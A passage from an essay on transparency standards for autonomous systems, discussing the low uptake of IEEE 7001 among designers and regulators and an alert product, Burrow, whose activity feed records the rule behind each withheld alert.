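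The low uptake is not surprising. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, observed that regulators never use many of the standards that exist. In the study by Schor and colleagues, 18 of the 22 interviewees did not use standards when designing what users see, and ten either didn't seem to know what an official standard was or named the GDPR, which is a law. IEEE had not yet published 7001, so these answers are not evidence of its later reputation, but they show that designers were unlikely to find it on their own. Regulators could create demand for the standard. Fisher and colleagues argue that certification sometimes has to consider why a system acted, because a car that speeds after misreading the limit has a different problem from one that speeds to avoid an accident.

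Some products offer something close to level 3 anyway. Besides the activity views of consumer agents, one example is Burrow, which emails alerts to analysts. Smikar's *System Activity*, a page of Burrow's manual, describes a feed of what the program has done in the last 48 hours. Users mostly open it to find out why they didn't get an email about something. They have to find the entry themselves instead of asking a question, but it gives the reason Burrow recorded when it held back the alert, for instance that the alert was less severe than the minimum they had set. Burrow can do this because fixed rules decide which alerts to send, so it can record the rule that applied.
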